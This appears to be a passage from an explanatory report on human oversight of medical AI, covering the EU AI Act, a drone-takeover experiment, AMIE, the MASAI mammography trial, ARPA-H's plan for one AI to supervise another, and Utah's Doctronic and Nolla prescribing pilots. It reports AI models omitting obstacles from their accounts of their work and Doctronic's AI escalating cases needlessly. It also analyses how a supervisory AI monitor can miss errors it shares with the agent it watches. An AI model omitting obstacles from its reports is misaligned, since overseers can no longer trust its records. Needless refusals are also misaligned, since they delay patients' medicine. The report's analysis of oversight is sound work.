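**Self-control** is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out. A drunk or exhausted physician would lack it, but Sterz and colleagues also apply the condition to attention. They consider oversight ineffective if the job is so dull that a normal person cannot keep her mind from wandering. Suppose the physician has two hours for 100 renewals, or 72 seconds each. Her mind may wander because nearly all of them are fine.

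**Fitting intentions** are those that suit the role, which here means wanting to reduce risk while giving proper weight to other interests. Paying the overseer for each approval works against this. Requiring her to write a report when she overrules the software, but not when she agrees with it, might do the same. Sterz and colleagues note that people who have to justify an override may let a bad output stand. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers cannot prevent ill intentions, but can make good ones more likely by making the job motivating and satisfying.

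Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. A physician who lacks causal power or epistemic access would therefore not be responsible for the harms she fails to stop, regardless of what she signed.

The conditions are better for diagnosing a bad arrangement than for predicting how well a good one will work. Sterz and colleagues say effectiveness comes in degrees and do not try to settle how much is enough in a given setting. The account is also somewhat circular. If epistemic access means knowing enough to spot the risk, then a physician who misses an error lacked it by definition, and someone still has to measure how many errors she catches.

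### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act gives a legal version of the overseer's job. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. As Sterz and colleagues quote it, the system must enable the people assigned to oversee it:

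- (a) "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and monitor it for anomalies
- (b) to keep in mind that they may come to trust its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- (c) "to correctly interpret" the output
- (d) to decide not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- (e) to interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure"

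These abilities overlap heavily with the four conditions. Items (d) and (e) concern causal power, while (a) and (c) concern epistemic access. A separate article requires organisations that use a system to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The law has no direct equivalent for intentions because it deals mostly with conduct.

The Act's wording has several weaknesses. All five items apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so what a particular hospital needs is uncertain until standards bodies or courts decide. Sterz and colleagues call the list a loose collection that mixes a stop button with a vague duty to enable understanding. They also find it odd that the Act names automation bias but not fatigue, low motivation or other biases. Knowing about automation bias may not help much anyway, since wrong advice misled even the trained physicians in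 the first Pakistani trial.

Article 14(4) has a more serious gap for clinical use, because it mentions the system's output but not its input. A physician could correctly interpret the apixaban renewal as a repeat of the old dose and still not know that the system had no kidney test.

The requirements do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment to the Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the kind of system.

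### An experiment with drones

Software can help an overseer by removing dangerous options, but if it removes all but one, she no longer decides anything. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how this affects people's sense of responsibility. They recruited 280 people online and analysed results from 274.

Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from an autonomous delivery drone. In every video the drone had a problem, such as bad weather, and a sound signaled the participant to take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

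One group could choose any of the six actions. For the other three groups, a simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine videos, the AI never greyed out the correct action. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience one. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

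Participants with a single option made better and faster decisions than any other group. They also felt less responsible for the crash, saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, and felt they knew less about it. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly in felt responsibility or accuracy. In fewer than 2% of decisions, participants rejected every action, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone.

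In this experiment, support made oversight safer only when it left the overseer only one option, and that was also when it weakened the overseer's sense of responsibility. Cutting the options from six to two did not weaken that sense, but it did not improve decisions either. According to the paper's abstract, views of the AI's responsibility did not change between groups, but the detailed results include a significant difference between the groups with one option and six. Views of the developer's responsibility did not differ.

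The participants were not experienced overseers, and no real drone was at risk. The study also measured how responsible people felt, which can differ from how responsible they were. No available action could have prevented the final crash, so arguably no participant was to blame for it. Those with several options still felt more responsible, presumably because the options looked real. Similarly, a physician who has a "reject" button but lacks the information to use it well could feel that the decision was hers without having much control over it.

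Faas and colleagues conclude that designers may remove bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains. For example, a renewal screen could block approval of apixaban when the patient has no recent kidney test. The physician could still order the test, call the patient or prescribe a short supply in the meantime.

### Three ways to divide the work

Three recent designs give the overseer very different jobs. One version of AMIE, Google's experimental medical interviewer, is allowed to question patients but not advise them. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, AI scores determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. ADVOCATE is a US government programme to build one AI that treats heart patients and another that supervises it.

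| | AMIE with guardrails | MASAI | ADVOCATE (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Interviews the patient, then drafts a diagnosis and plan | Scores each mammogram for cancer risk and marks suspicious areas | Manages the patient's care, including some prescriptions |
| Who checks | One physician, in every case | One radiologist for most scans, two for the riskiest tenth | A second AI, which sends some cases to a clinician |
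| When a decision takes effect | After the physician authorises it | After the radiologists decide | At once, unless the second AI holds it back |

### An AI that may ask but not advise

The process in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* has five steps:

1. AMIE takes the patient's history by text, forms a provisional list of diagnoses and asks further questions to choose between them.
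2. A separate program screens each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual medical advice.
3. AMIE summarises what it has heard, and the patient can correct it.
4. AMIE writes a structured note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
5. A physician reads the note beside the full transcript, edits what she likes, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

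The researchers tested this with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. Early-career primary care doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same job under the same rules. Raters found no medical advice in 90% of AMIE's interviews and no definite medical advice in the rest. In the cases AMIE prepared, the leading diagnosis was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the doctors. The clinicians had no training in this unusual way of working, so the comparison probably understates their ability.

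The supervising physicians had strong causal power, since no advice reached a patient without their approval. They used this power often, and across all groups they judged that about 40% of the sections they reviewed needed a clinically significant edit. They accepted AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios.

Independent raters thought that the physicians' edits made AMIE's diagnoses more appropriate in only about 4 of the 60 scenarios and less appropriate in 13. This may partly reflect disagreement about the purpose of the notes, since some physicians edited with billing or later care in mind. The physicians did consistently correct details that AMIE had invented. Even so, the raters approved of the physician's final decision in only half of AMIE's cases, and they usually objected that the physician had not edited the notes appropriately.

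The physician had better epistemic access than in a typical renewal queue, because she could check the note against the patient's own words. But she could learn only what AMIE had asked about. AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning symptoms listed for each scenario, more than either group of clinicians, although even a good clinician would not ask about all of them. In interviews, physicians said they wanted more flexible ways to contact the patient themselves.

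Reviewing a case took a physician about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. The review was still demanding, partly because AMIE's notes were long. A service that cut review time further would save money by reducing the physician oversight that makes this design safe.

### A score that decides how many people look

Screening programmes in Europe normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish trial tested whether AI could show where the second reading was worth having. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how it worked:

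1. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of scans fell into each band.
2. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but the AI's marks on the image stayed hidden until they had finished their own reading.
4. For the riskiest 1% of scans, they had instructions to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

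The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this process or to standard double reading. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, with no significant rise in false alarms. The number of readings fell by 44.2%.

A screening method could find more cancers by picking up slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. A more informative measure is the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings after a scan that seemed normal. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard double reading group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

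Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI support in the trial, 82 compared with 93, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The trial does show that AI support, with far fewer readings, was not meaningfully worse by the standard the researchers set in advance. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

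This is much stronger evidence than a simulation because the researchers followed real patients for two years. The design also accounts for the overseer's limits. It directs scarce attention to the scans most likely to need it, and it hides the marks so that the radiologist can form her own view first. The visible score could still influence her, and she might relax when it is low. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that the team is now studying how the AI affects radiologists' reading.

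The trial provides no evidence for removing the human reader, because at least one radiologist read every scan. Jessie Gommers told The ASCO Post that the study "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI". Science Media Centre Spain also points out that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. A renewal service that sent high-risk requests to a physician and low-risk requests straight to the pharmacy would resemble MASAI, but no clinician would read the low-risk requests, an arrangement MASAI did not test.

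### An AI that watches another AI

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency, wants to go further. In *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), it invited teams to build an AI agent that a clinician would "prescribe" to people with heart failure or a past heart attack. The process would run like this:

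1. The clinical agent talks with the patient and reads her medical record and data from devices she wears.
2. It proposes or takes an action, which could be a change to her prescriptions. Its remit would include drugs for atrial fibrillation, the usual name for the irregular heartbeat in the apixaban case.
3. A supervisory agent examines what the patient said and what the clinical agent proposes. It estimates how risky, urgent, accurate and uncertain the proposal is.
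4. It lets the action proceed or sends it to a clinician.
5. If the clinical agent's reasoning deteriorates, the supervisory agent puts it into a safe mode.

ARPA-H says the supervisory agent's goal is "to get past the current paradigm where providers need to review and approve" outputs. It has since chosen Stanford University to build the agent. According to ARPA-H, the agent will filter out unusual cases, apply fixed rules, and then use a research agent to audit claims and give reasons for its verdicts. Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the programme, told Fierce Healthcare that the supervisory agent would be harder to build than the clinical one.

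A supervisory agent has much less of a problem with self-control than a person does, but it may not have any information that the clinical agent lacks. Two AI systems can make the same mistake because they learned from similar data, run on the same underlying model, or read the same incomplete record.

If both agents share a blind spot, many more errors can get through. ARPA-H wants the clinical agent's serious error rate to be below 3% by the end of development. Suppose, for illustration, that the clinical agent makes 300 serious errors in 10,000 decisions and the supervisory agent catches 95% of them, so 15 get through. Now suppose that 60 of the 300 come from a shared blind spot. The supervisory agent catches none of those and 95% of the other 240, so 72 get through, nearly five times as many.

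ARPA-H requires teams to develop and train the two agents independently, partly to reduce what it calls "AI sycophancy". But it also rules out building a foundation model from scratch, so both agents will be built on existing models, possibly the same one. Both will also learn from patient records at the same health systems. If those records often lack a recent kidney test, perhaps neither agent will learn to notice when one is missing.

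The published targets do not include a measure of errors that both agents miss. One target is for the supervisory agent to judge the clinical agent's accuracy correctly more than 95% of the time. If that percentage covers all decisions, a supervisor that approved everything would score 97% when 3% of decisions are wrong. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which will evaluate the programme independently, could better measure how often both agents miss an error by planting errors of kinds that current models tend to share.

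Fixed rules are one defence, since they do not inherit a model's habits. Updoc, one of the three teams building a clinical agent, plans to check every proposed action against rules written by clinicians. Such rules can block a prescription renewal when the patient has not had a kidney test, but only if the clinicians thought to include that case.

People would still have an important job in this design, but they would do most of it before and after the agent acts. Baum and colleagues call the early part "anticipatory" oversight. They argue that reviewing each of an agent's actions defeats the purpose of delegating, while watching for overall patterns may reveal a harm only after it has happened. The overseer should therefore set the agent's rules, values and escalation conditions in advance, then revise these after inspecting its records. In a clinic, she might forbid the agent to raise a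 dose of a blood thinner, then learn from the first month's records that she should also have added a rule about kidney function.

This only works if the records are truthful. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI (November 2026) reported that in two tests its new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made these omissions much less common. These tests were not clinical, but the same omission could mislead any of these overseers. If an agent cannot open a patient's laboratory results and renews her drug without saying so, the record looks like one where the results were normal. The hospital's own record system could log whether the agent opened the results and block the renewal if it had not.

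## What happened when Utah let AI renew and issue prescriptions?

Utah is running a trial in which physicians are meant to reduce their oversight of an AI's prescribing decisions in stages. The AI belongs to Doctronic, a company that has offered a chatbot for health questions since 2023 and also sells video visits with physicians. State law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can waive such rules for one company for a limited time if the relevant regulator agrees. This arrangement is called a regulatory sandbox.

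The contract for the pilot is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although it is titled a draft, the state and Doctronic signed it in October 2025. The Utah Department of Commerce's press release of January 6, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), described the pilot as the country's first state-approved program to let AI take part legally in decisions about renewals. It called the AI autonomous, but for at least the first seven months a physician approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy.

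### A renewal, step by step

The contract sets out this process:

1. The patient opens an account and proves her identity through an outside verification company.
2. She photographs the bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name on the prescription is hers. If it can't, the request ends there.
3. The system queries Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions that pharmacies have filled. If it finds a more recent prescription, perhaps with a different dose, it escalates the case to a physician.
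4. The AI asks what she takes the drug for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent changes in her health, and whether she has had the appropriate laboratory tests.
5. It applies clinical guidelines, then either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case.

The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI produced the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

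The AI may renew only drugs on an approved list of about 190, which excludes injectables and short courses of antibiotics. It may not start a new drug, change a dose, or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

Apixaban was on the state's approved list. The woman in the invented case could have passed all of these steps, because her label, pharmacy record and honest answers would have matched. The AI would have asked whether she had gotten her tests, but a truthful "yes" would not have included the results.

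### Three phases and a change in the counting

The contract reduces physician review in three phases.

| Phase | Cases covered, in the contract as signed | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, after it has gone out |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Later accounts describe the count differently. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot used to advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now, at least for leaving phase 1, each group of medicines advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the state has approved the move.

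The new rule is considerably safer. If 2% of requests are for blood thinners, physicians might have checked about five of these under the old rule before the AI began renewing them without prior review. Under the new rule, they check 250.

It also makes phase 1 much longer. The contract's drug list has at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular, metabolic and mental health drugs. If the groups follow these classes, physicians will have to approve at least 2,250 renewals before the last group leaves phase 1.

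Press descriptions of phase 2 also differ from the contract. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, published seven months into the pilot, reports that the company will check 10% of cases in that phase. The contract requires physicians to check all of them, and the state told its medical board in April that clinicians must review phase 2 prescriptions soon after the AI issues them. The contract is the more reliable source, and the 10% figure resembles its rule for phase 3.

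The pilot was still in phase 1 when Fierce Healthcare wrote about it. Its original term ended in October 2026, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that any continuation requires a decision and is not automatic. The office's list of contract changes includes no extension and no group that has reached phase 2. The service still seemed to be open in mid-November, when Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) described how to use it. The public record therefore does not yet show what happens when this AI renews prescriptions without a physician's prior approval.

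### The first results

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals. Fierce Healthcare, which reported these percentages, noted that the sample was small but didn't give the number of cases.

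The AI did not recommend renewal in the other 28% of cases. Physicians agreed with 69% of its clinical escalations and thought the other 31% were overly cautious.

Per 1,000 requests, the results would look roughly like this, if all the cases the AI did not renew count as clinical escalations:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second physician agreed | 43 |
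| AI recommended renewal, neither physician agreed | 22 |
| AI escalated, physician agreed | 193 |
| AI escalated, physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

The 97% figure is weak evidence of accuracy. A second physician looked only at cases where the first had doubts, so the second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If two physicians had each approved 91% of renewals at random, without reading them, over 99% would have had at least one approval. A fairer test would also have sent some of the first physician's approvals to a second physician.

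Both physicians withheld approval from the same renewals in about 3% of the recommended cases, whereas by chance alone this would have happened in less than 1%. They were probably reacting to something real in those cases, which are the ones most worth investigating.

Even perfect agreement between the physicians and the AI would not show that the renewals were right. The physicians judged whether each renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered, so they would tend to miss anything the AI had failed to find out. They also worked for Doctronic, which has an obvious interest in the result, though that does not mean they were careless or biased. And a physician who has seen the AI's recommendation may be inclined to accept it, as the experiments on automation bias found.

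Physicians also disagree with one another, so a human baseline helps in interpreting such figures. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* says the state expects companies to publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI, compared with how often they disagree among themselves. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as with each other. This suggests that many disagreements were ordinary differences of opinion. However, agreement rates cannot reveal errors that everyone missed, because two physicians who read the same incomplete summary may agree and both be wrong.

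Doctronic's proposal to the state cites an earlier study comparing its AI with board-certified clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Both of Doctronic's founders were among the researchers. Urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, so the study provides little evidence about whether an old prescription is still suitable.

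### What to do about excessive caution

In its slides, the state calls the AI's overcaution a good thing. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Both reactions are reasonable. A needless escalation takes up a physician's time and may delay a patient's medicine, and if nearly a third of escalations are needless, the service is less useful than it could be.

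But a change that stops the AI from escalating the 87 cases in the table where it was overcautious might also stop it from escalating some of the 193 that physicians thought it was right to escalate. And if Doctronic loosened the AI's thresholds after 200 renewals, those renewals would provide little evidence about how the new version handles borderline patients, who are the ones the change affects. Under the contract as signed, the patient count does not restart when the software changes.

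It also sets no minimum for the rates that Doctronic must measure in phase 1, which include the share of requests the AI approves and the share of its decisions that physicians agree with. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that an AI ordinarily has to meet a numeric agreement rate before it moves on. How agreement is defined could decide whether Doctronic meets such a rate, since its agreement rate over the same five months was 91% or 97% depending on whether the second physician counts.

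### A less flattering set of figures

In October 2026 the public radio station KUER published data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained from the state. Nonalgorithmic summarises the report. Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and there was a safety concern.

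The AI has therefore completed at most about a quarter of requests by itself, far fewer than the 72% in the May results would suggest. The earlier figure may count only requests that reached a clinical decision. Patients may also have asked for drugs that are not on the list, failed the identity check or given up.

In phase 1, a physician could stop a bad renewal before the pharmacy received it, so the 13 cases should not be counted as injuries. If physicians reviewed close to 600 renewals, 13 would be about 2% of them, similar to the 3% that neither physician approved in the earlier results. If they reviewed fewer, the rate would be higher. A rate of 2% would matter a great deal in phase 3, when a physician would see at most a tenth of such renewals, and only after the AI had sent them.

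With fewer than 600 completed renewals, at most two groups of medicines could have reached 250 each, assuming only those renewals count. Under the old threshold of 250 prescriptions in total, the pilot could already have applied to leave phase 1.

Doctronic reports 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events. The state published these results and, according to Nonalgorithmic, only later began reviewing them, using ten volunteer clinicians instead of an official auditor. Volunteers can do this well, particularly if they see the patients' full records, but it would have been better to start the review before publication.

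### How much a few hundred safe renewals can prove

*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status update from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy about three months after the launch, said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. The state described the risk as minor to moderate at most in cases where the AI and physicians disagreed. An outside security test had found possible weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately, though the state thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

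An absence of incidents is good news, but 250 cases are too few to rule out a serious problem. If each renewal independently has a probability *p* of causing serious harm, the chance of seeing none in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which is where the rule of thumb for rare disasters comes from. By that rule:

- After 250 renewals without serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%, or 1 in 83.
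- After 1,250, it could be as high as about 0.24%, or 1 in 417.

If the service then renewed 10,000 prescriptions a year, these rates would mean 120 and 24 serious harms a year. The true numbers may be far lower, or zero, but the first two phases are too small to show whether they are.

Even these limits are generous, partly because in phase 1 they apply to the AI together with a physician who can stop a harmful renewal. If physicians stopped three dangerous renewals out of 250 and no patient was harmed, the record would look perfect even though the AI had made a dangerous decision in 1.2% of cases. The number of dangerous renewals that physicians stop is therefore more informative in phase 1 than the number of injuries.

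The limits also depend on somebody noticing the harm. Doctronic must report any adverse outcome it becomes aware of, but a woman who bleeds six weeks after a renewal will go to a hospital, which may never contact Doctronic. The physicians who review cases in phases 1 and 2 judge the AI's decision and its interview with the patient. The contract schedules a systematic review of clinical outcomes only in phase 3, once a year.

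In Phase 3, reviewers read a random sample of renewals. If they read a share *s* of them and *k* are harmful, the chance that they read at least one harmful renewal is 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ. The table gives this chance for the two ends of the range in the contract.

| Share of renewals sampled | Chance of including at least one of 5 harmful renewals | Harmful renewals needed for a 95% chance of including one |
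|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |

If reviewers read a 10% sample and five of all the renewals were harmful, they would have a 41% chance of seeing at least one of the five. They also have to recognise a harmful renewal when they read it. If they recognised 60% of the harmful renewals they read, the chance of catching at least one would fall to 27%.

Sampling works much better for common faults. If the AI mishandled 2% of renewals in a way that reviewers could easily see, a sample of 200 would almost certainly include at least one of them. For rare and serious faults, the state could have physicians read every renewal of the riskiest drugs and sample the rest more lightly. The contract adds a quarterly analysis of escalated cases, but this leaves out the dangerous cases, in which the AI failed to detect a reason for doubt.

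### The medical board asks the state to stop

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot after it had begun. On April 20, 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter recommending that the state suspend it immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, check for side effects and new interactions, make sure the drug still works, and adjust the dose if needed. Without this, it warned, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board also objected that the state had not consulted it.

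The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the proposal before launch and that the state had adopted many of their changes. They also pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal, which they said already met the standard of care. In a footnote, they reproached the members for agreeing on the letter outside a public meeting.

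The reply fairly answers the demand for immediate suspension, because few patients were at risk from the AI's judgement while physicians approved everything, provided they read the cases properly. It answers the board's main objection much less well, since that objection applies most strongly to phases 2 and 3, when this protection would weaken. Officials promised not to advance the pilot until it had shown consistent safety, but the board could reasonably ask what evidence would be enough to show that.

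The board's letter also has a weakness. It compares the AI with a careful physician who reassesses the patient at every refill, but many refills involve no such reassessment. The state later noted that clinicians often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, though it conceded that good national data on how closely they look are scarce. In a proper comparison, independent reviewers would examine Doctronic's renewals and ordinary ones from Utah clinics without knowing which were which. Neither side cited such a study.

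Relations have since improved. The board and the state set up a joint working group, which now sees new proposals before the state approves them. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, was still critical in July. Speaking for himself in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), he recalled the state's message as, "And no, you don't have a say in it."

### Health records that the AI does not see

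Critics also objected that the AI decides without the patient's medical record. In a commentary in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Jaiswal and colleagues wrote that Doctronic's public materials do not show that the AI has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. Nonalgorithmic quotes their conclusion that the system's rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system does not have.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 6, 2026) addresses the question. It describes a Surescripts record as a list of what pharmacies have dispensed, whereas a full medical record may include kidney tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and a specialist's note that the patient should stop the drug. The memorandum concedes that the missing information matters most in the long-term treatment of chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

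The state considered three options:

- **Require the record.** Doctronic could renew a drug only if it had retrieved the patient's record or she had agreed to a free video visit.
- **Encourage it.** Doctronic would recommend retrieving the record or having the free visit, and would note the reason if the patient declined.
- **Change nothing.**

It recommended the second, arguing mainly that clinicians in ordinary care often prescribe without the record too. Emergency physicians and telehealth services regularly prescribe with an incomplete history. In Utah, a pharmacist may dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's permission, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. A strict requirement would also exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate and may be the people the service could help most.

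The comparison with ordinary care has limits, as the memorandum notes. An emergency physician can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know her. An emergency refill is also a stopgap, whereas Doctronic's renewals can cover 90 days and be repeated.

The memorandum is less convincing when it argues that the approved list already leaves out the drugs for which a record matters most. It says the list excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring, but it also proposes laboratory tests for patients on three drugs that were on the list, the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone. The list also included levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that needs blood tests too.

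The proposals for individual drugs are more protective than the general recommendation. For apixaban, the AI would ask before every refill about bleeding, signs of a stroke caused by bleeding, recent use of painkillers such as aspirin, and planned surgery. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The first renewal would last only 30 days. A physician would see the patient at about day 90 to check her kidneys and whether she still needed the drug, and a physician would review the case twice a year after that. Doctronic could not release the drug without current laboratory results on file.

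That last rule would probably have prevented the renewal in the invented case, because it does not depend on what the AI detects or what the patient knows. But it may not be in force. In its list of changes to Doctronic's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it has removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug that the memorandum also recommended removing, and butalbital, a headache drug. The list does not mention the safeguards for blood thinners. They may appear in a separate protocol, but patients and pharmacists should be able to find out whether they apply.

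### The harm of a late refill

Doctronic and the state both argue that leaving things as they are also harms patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites estimates that not taking medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable costs. A new patient in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while the AI could renew an eligible prescription in minutes. Someone who runs out of a blood thinner while waiting may have a stroke, which a review of AI errors would not include.

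The argument is sound, but the national figures are much too high as an estimate of what a renewal service could achieve. People stop taking medicines for many reasons, including side effects, forgetfulness and cost. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty in getting the prescription, but he included people who cannot afford the drug. The state cites emergency refills as a precedent, but they also weaken the case, because a patient whose pharmacy has her prescription on file may already be able to avoid running out.

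Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of Doctronic's users would otherwise have gone without their medicine, and that 1% of those would have suffered serious harm as a result. In 10,000 renewals, the service would prevent five serious harms. It would do more good than harm only if the AI caused fewer than five extra serious harms compared with ordinary renewals, a rate of 0.05%. The first 1,250 patients could at best show that this rate was probably below 0.24%. Showing that it was below 0.05% would take about 6,000 renewals without any serious harm.

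If a fifth of users would otherwise have gone without their medicine, the service would prevent 20 serious harms, and it could make many more errors and still prevent more harm than it caused. The benefit therefore depends heavily on who uses it. Doctronic could ask each patient how many days of medicine she has left and whether she has a doctor who would renew it. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had only anecdotes about benefits, such as round-the-clock service in several languages, because it had scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases. That is understandable for a safety trial, but nobody can yet weigh the harm from errors against the harm from going without medicine.

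### Nolla and the first new prescriptions

Utah has meanwhile extended the experiment to two more companies, Legion Health and August AI, which have renewal pilots. Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that in October 2026 the state announced pilots also covering acne and physical therapy after childbirth. In the acne pilot, Nolla Health's AI may diagnose patients and start them on treatments they have never had.

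This delegates more to the AI than a renewal does, because no physician has already decided that the patient should have the drug. The state has limited the possible harm in other ways. Nolla's AI may prescribe only treatments that patients put on the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, and not pills such as isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug. Built-in rules block or escalate requests from anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne or a known reason not to use the treatment.

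The two pilots reduce human review in a similar order, but Nolla's conditions are stricter.

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew a drug from a list of about 190 | Diagnose acne and start a treatment for the skin |
| Review before the prescription goes out | One physician, and a second if the first has doubts | Two independent physicians, who must both approve |
| Condition for ending that review | 250 prescriptions in the drug group and the state's approval | At least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stop" over hundreds of cases, and the state's approval |
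| Final stage | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month | Physicians review at least 10% each month, and every reported injury or disagreement |

Between the first and final stages, physicians review Nolla's prescriptions every week after the AI has issued them, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The first stage needs hundreds of cases, but the state does not specify how many. If it needs 300 and none leads to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1%, by the same calculation as before. That upper limit is only slightly lower than the one for Doctronic's first 250 patients, but an unsuitable skin cream is much less likely to kill anyone than an unsuitable dose of a blood thinner.

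The requirement of no missed hard stops is an improvement because reviewers can check it against facts, without relying on an opinion that the AI may have influenced. For example, they can check whether the AI prescribed to a patient whose file records a pregnancy. The 95% agreement rate has the same limits as Doctronic's figures. Doctronic's results would meet that mark if one approval out of two were enough, but not if only the first physician's opinion counted.

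Nolla must report a severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing all of the AI's prescriptions. This safeguard works only if someone connects the injury with the prescription. A patient whose face burns after she applies a new cream will probably suspect the cream, but one who has taken the same blood thinner for years and bleeds weeks after a renewal has much less reason to suspect the renewal.

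## Who is morally responsible when a delegated decision harms a patient?

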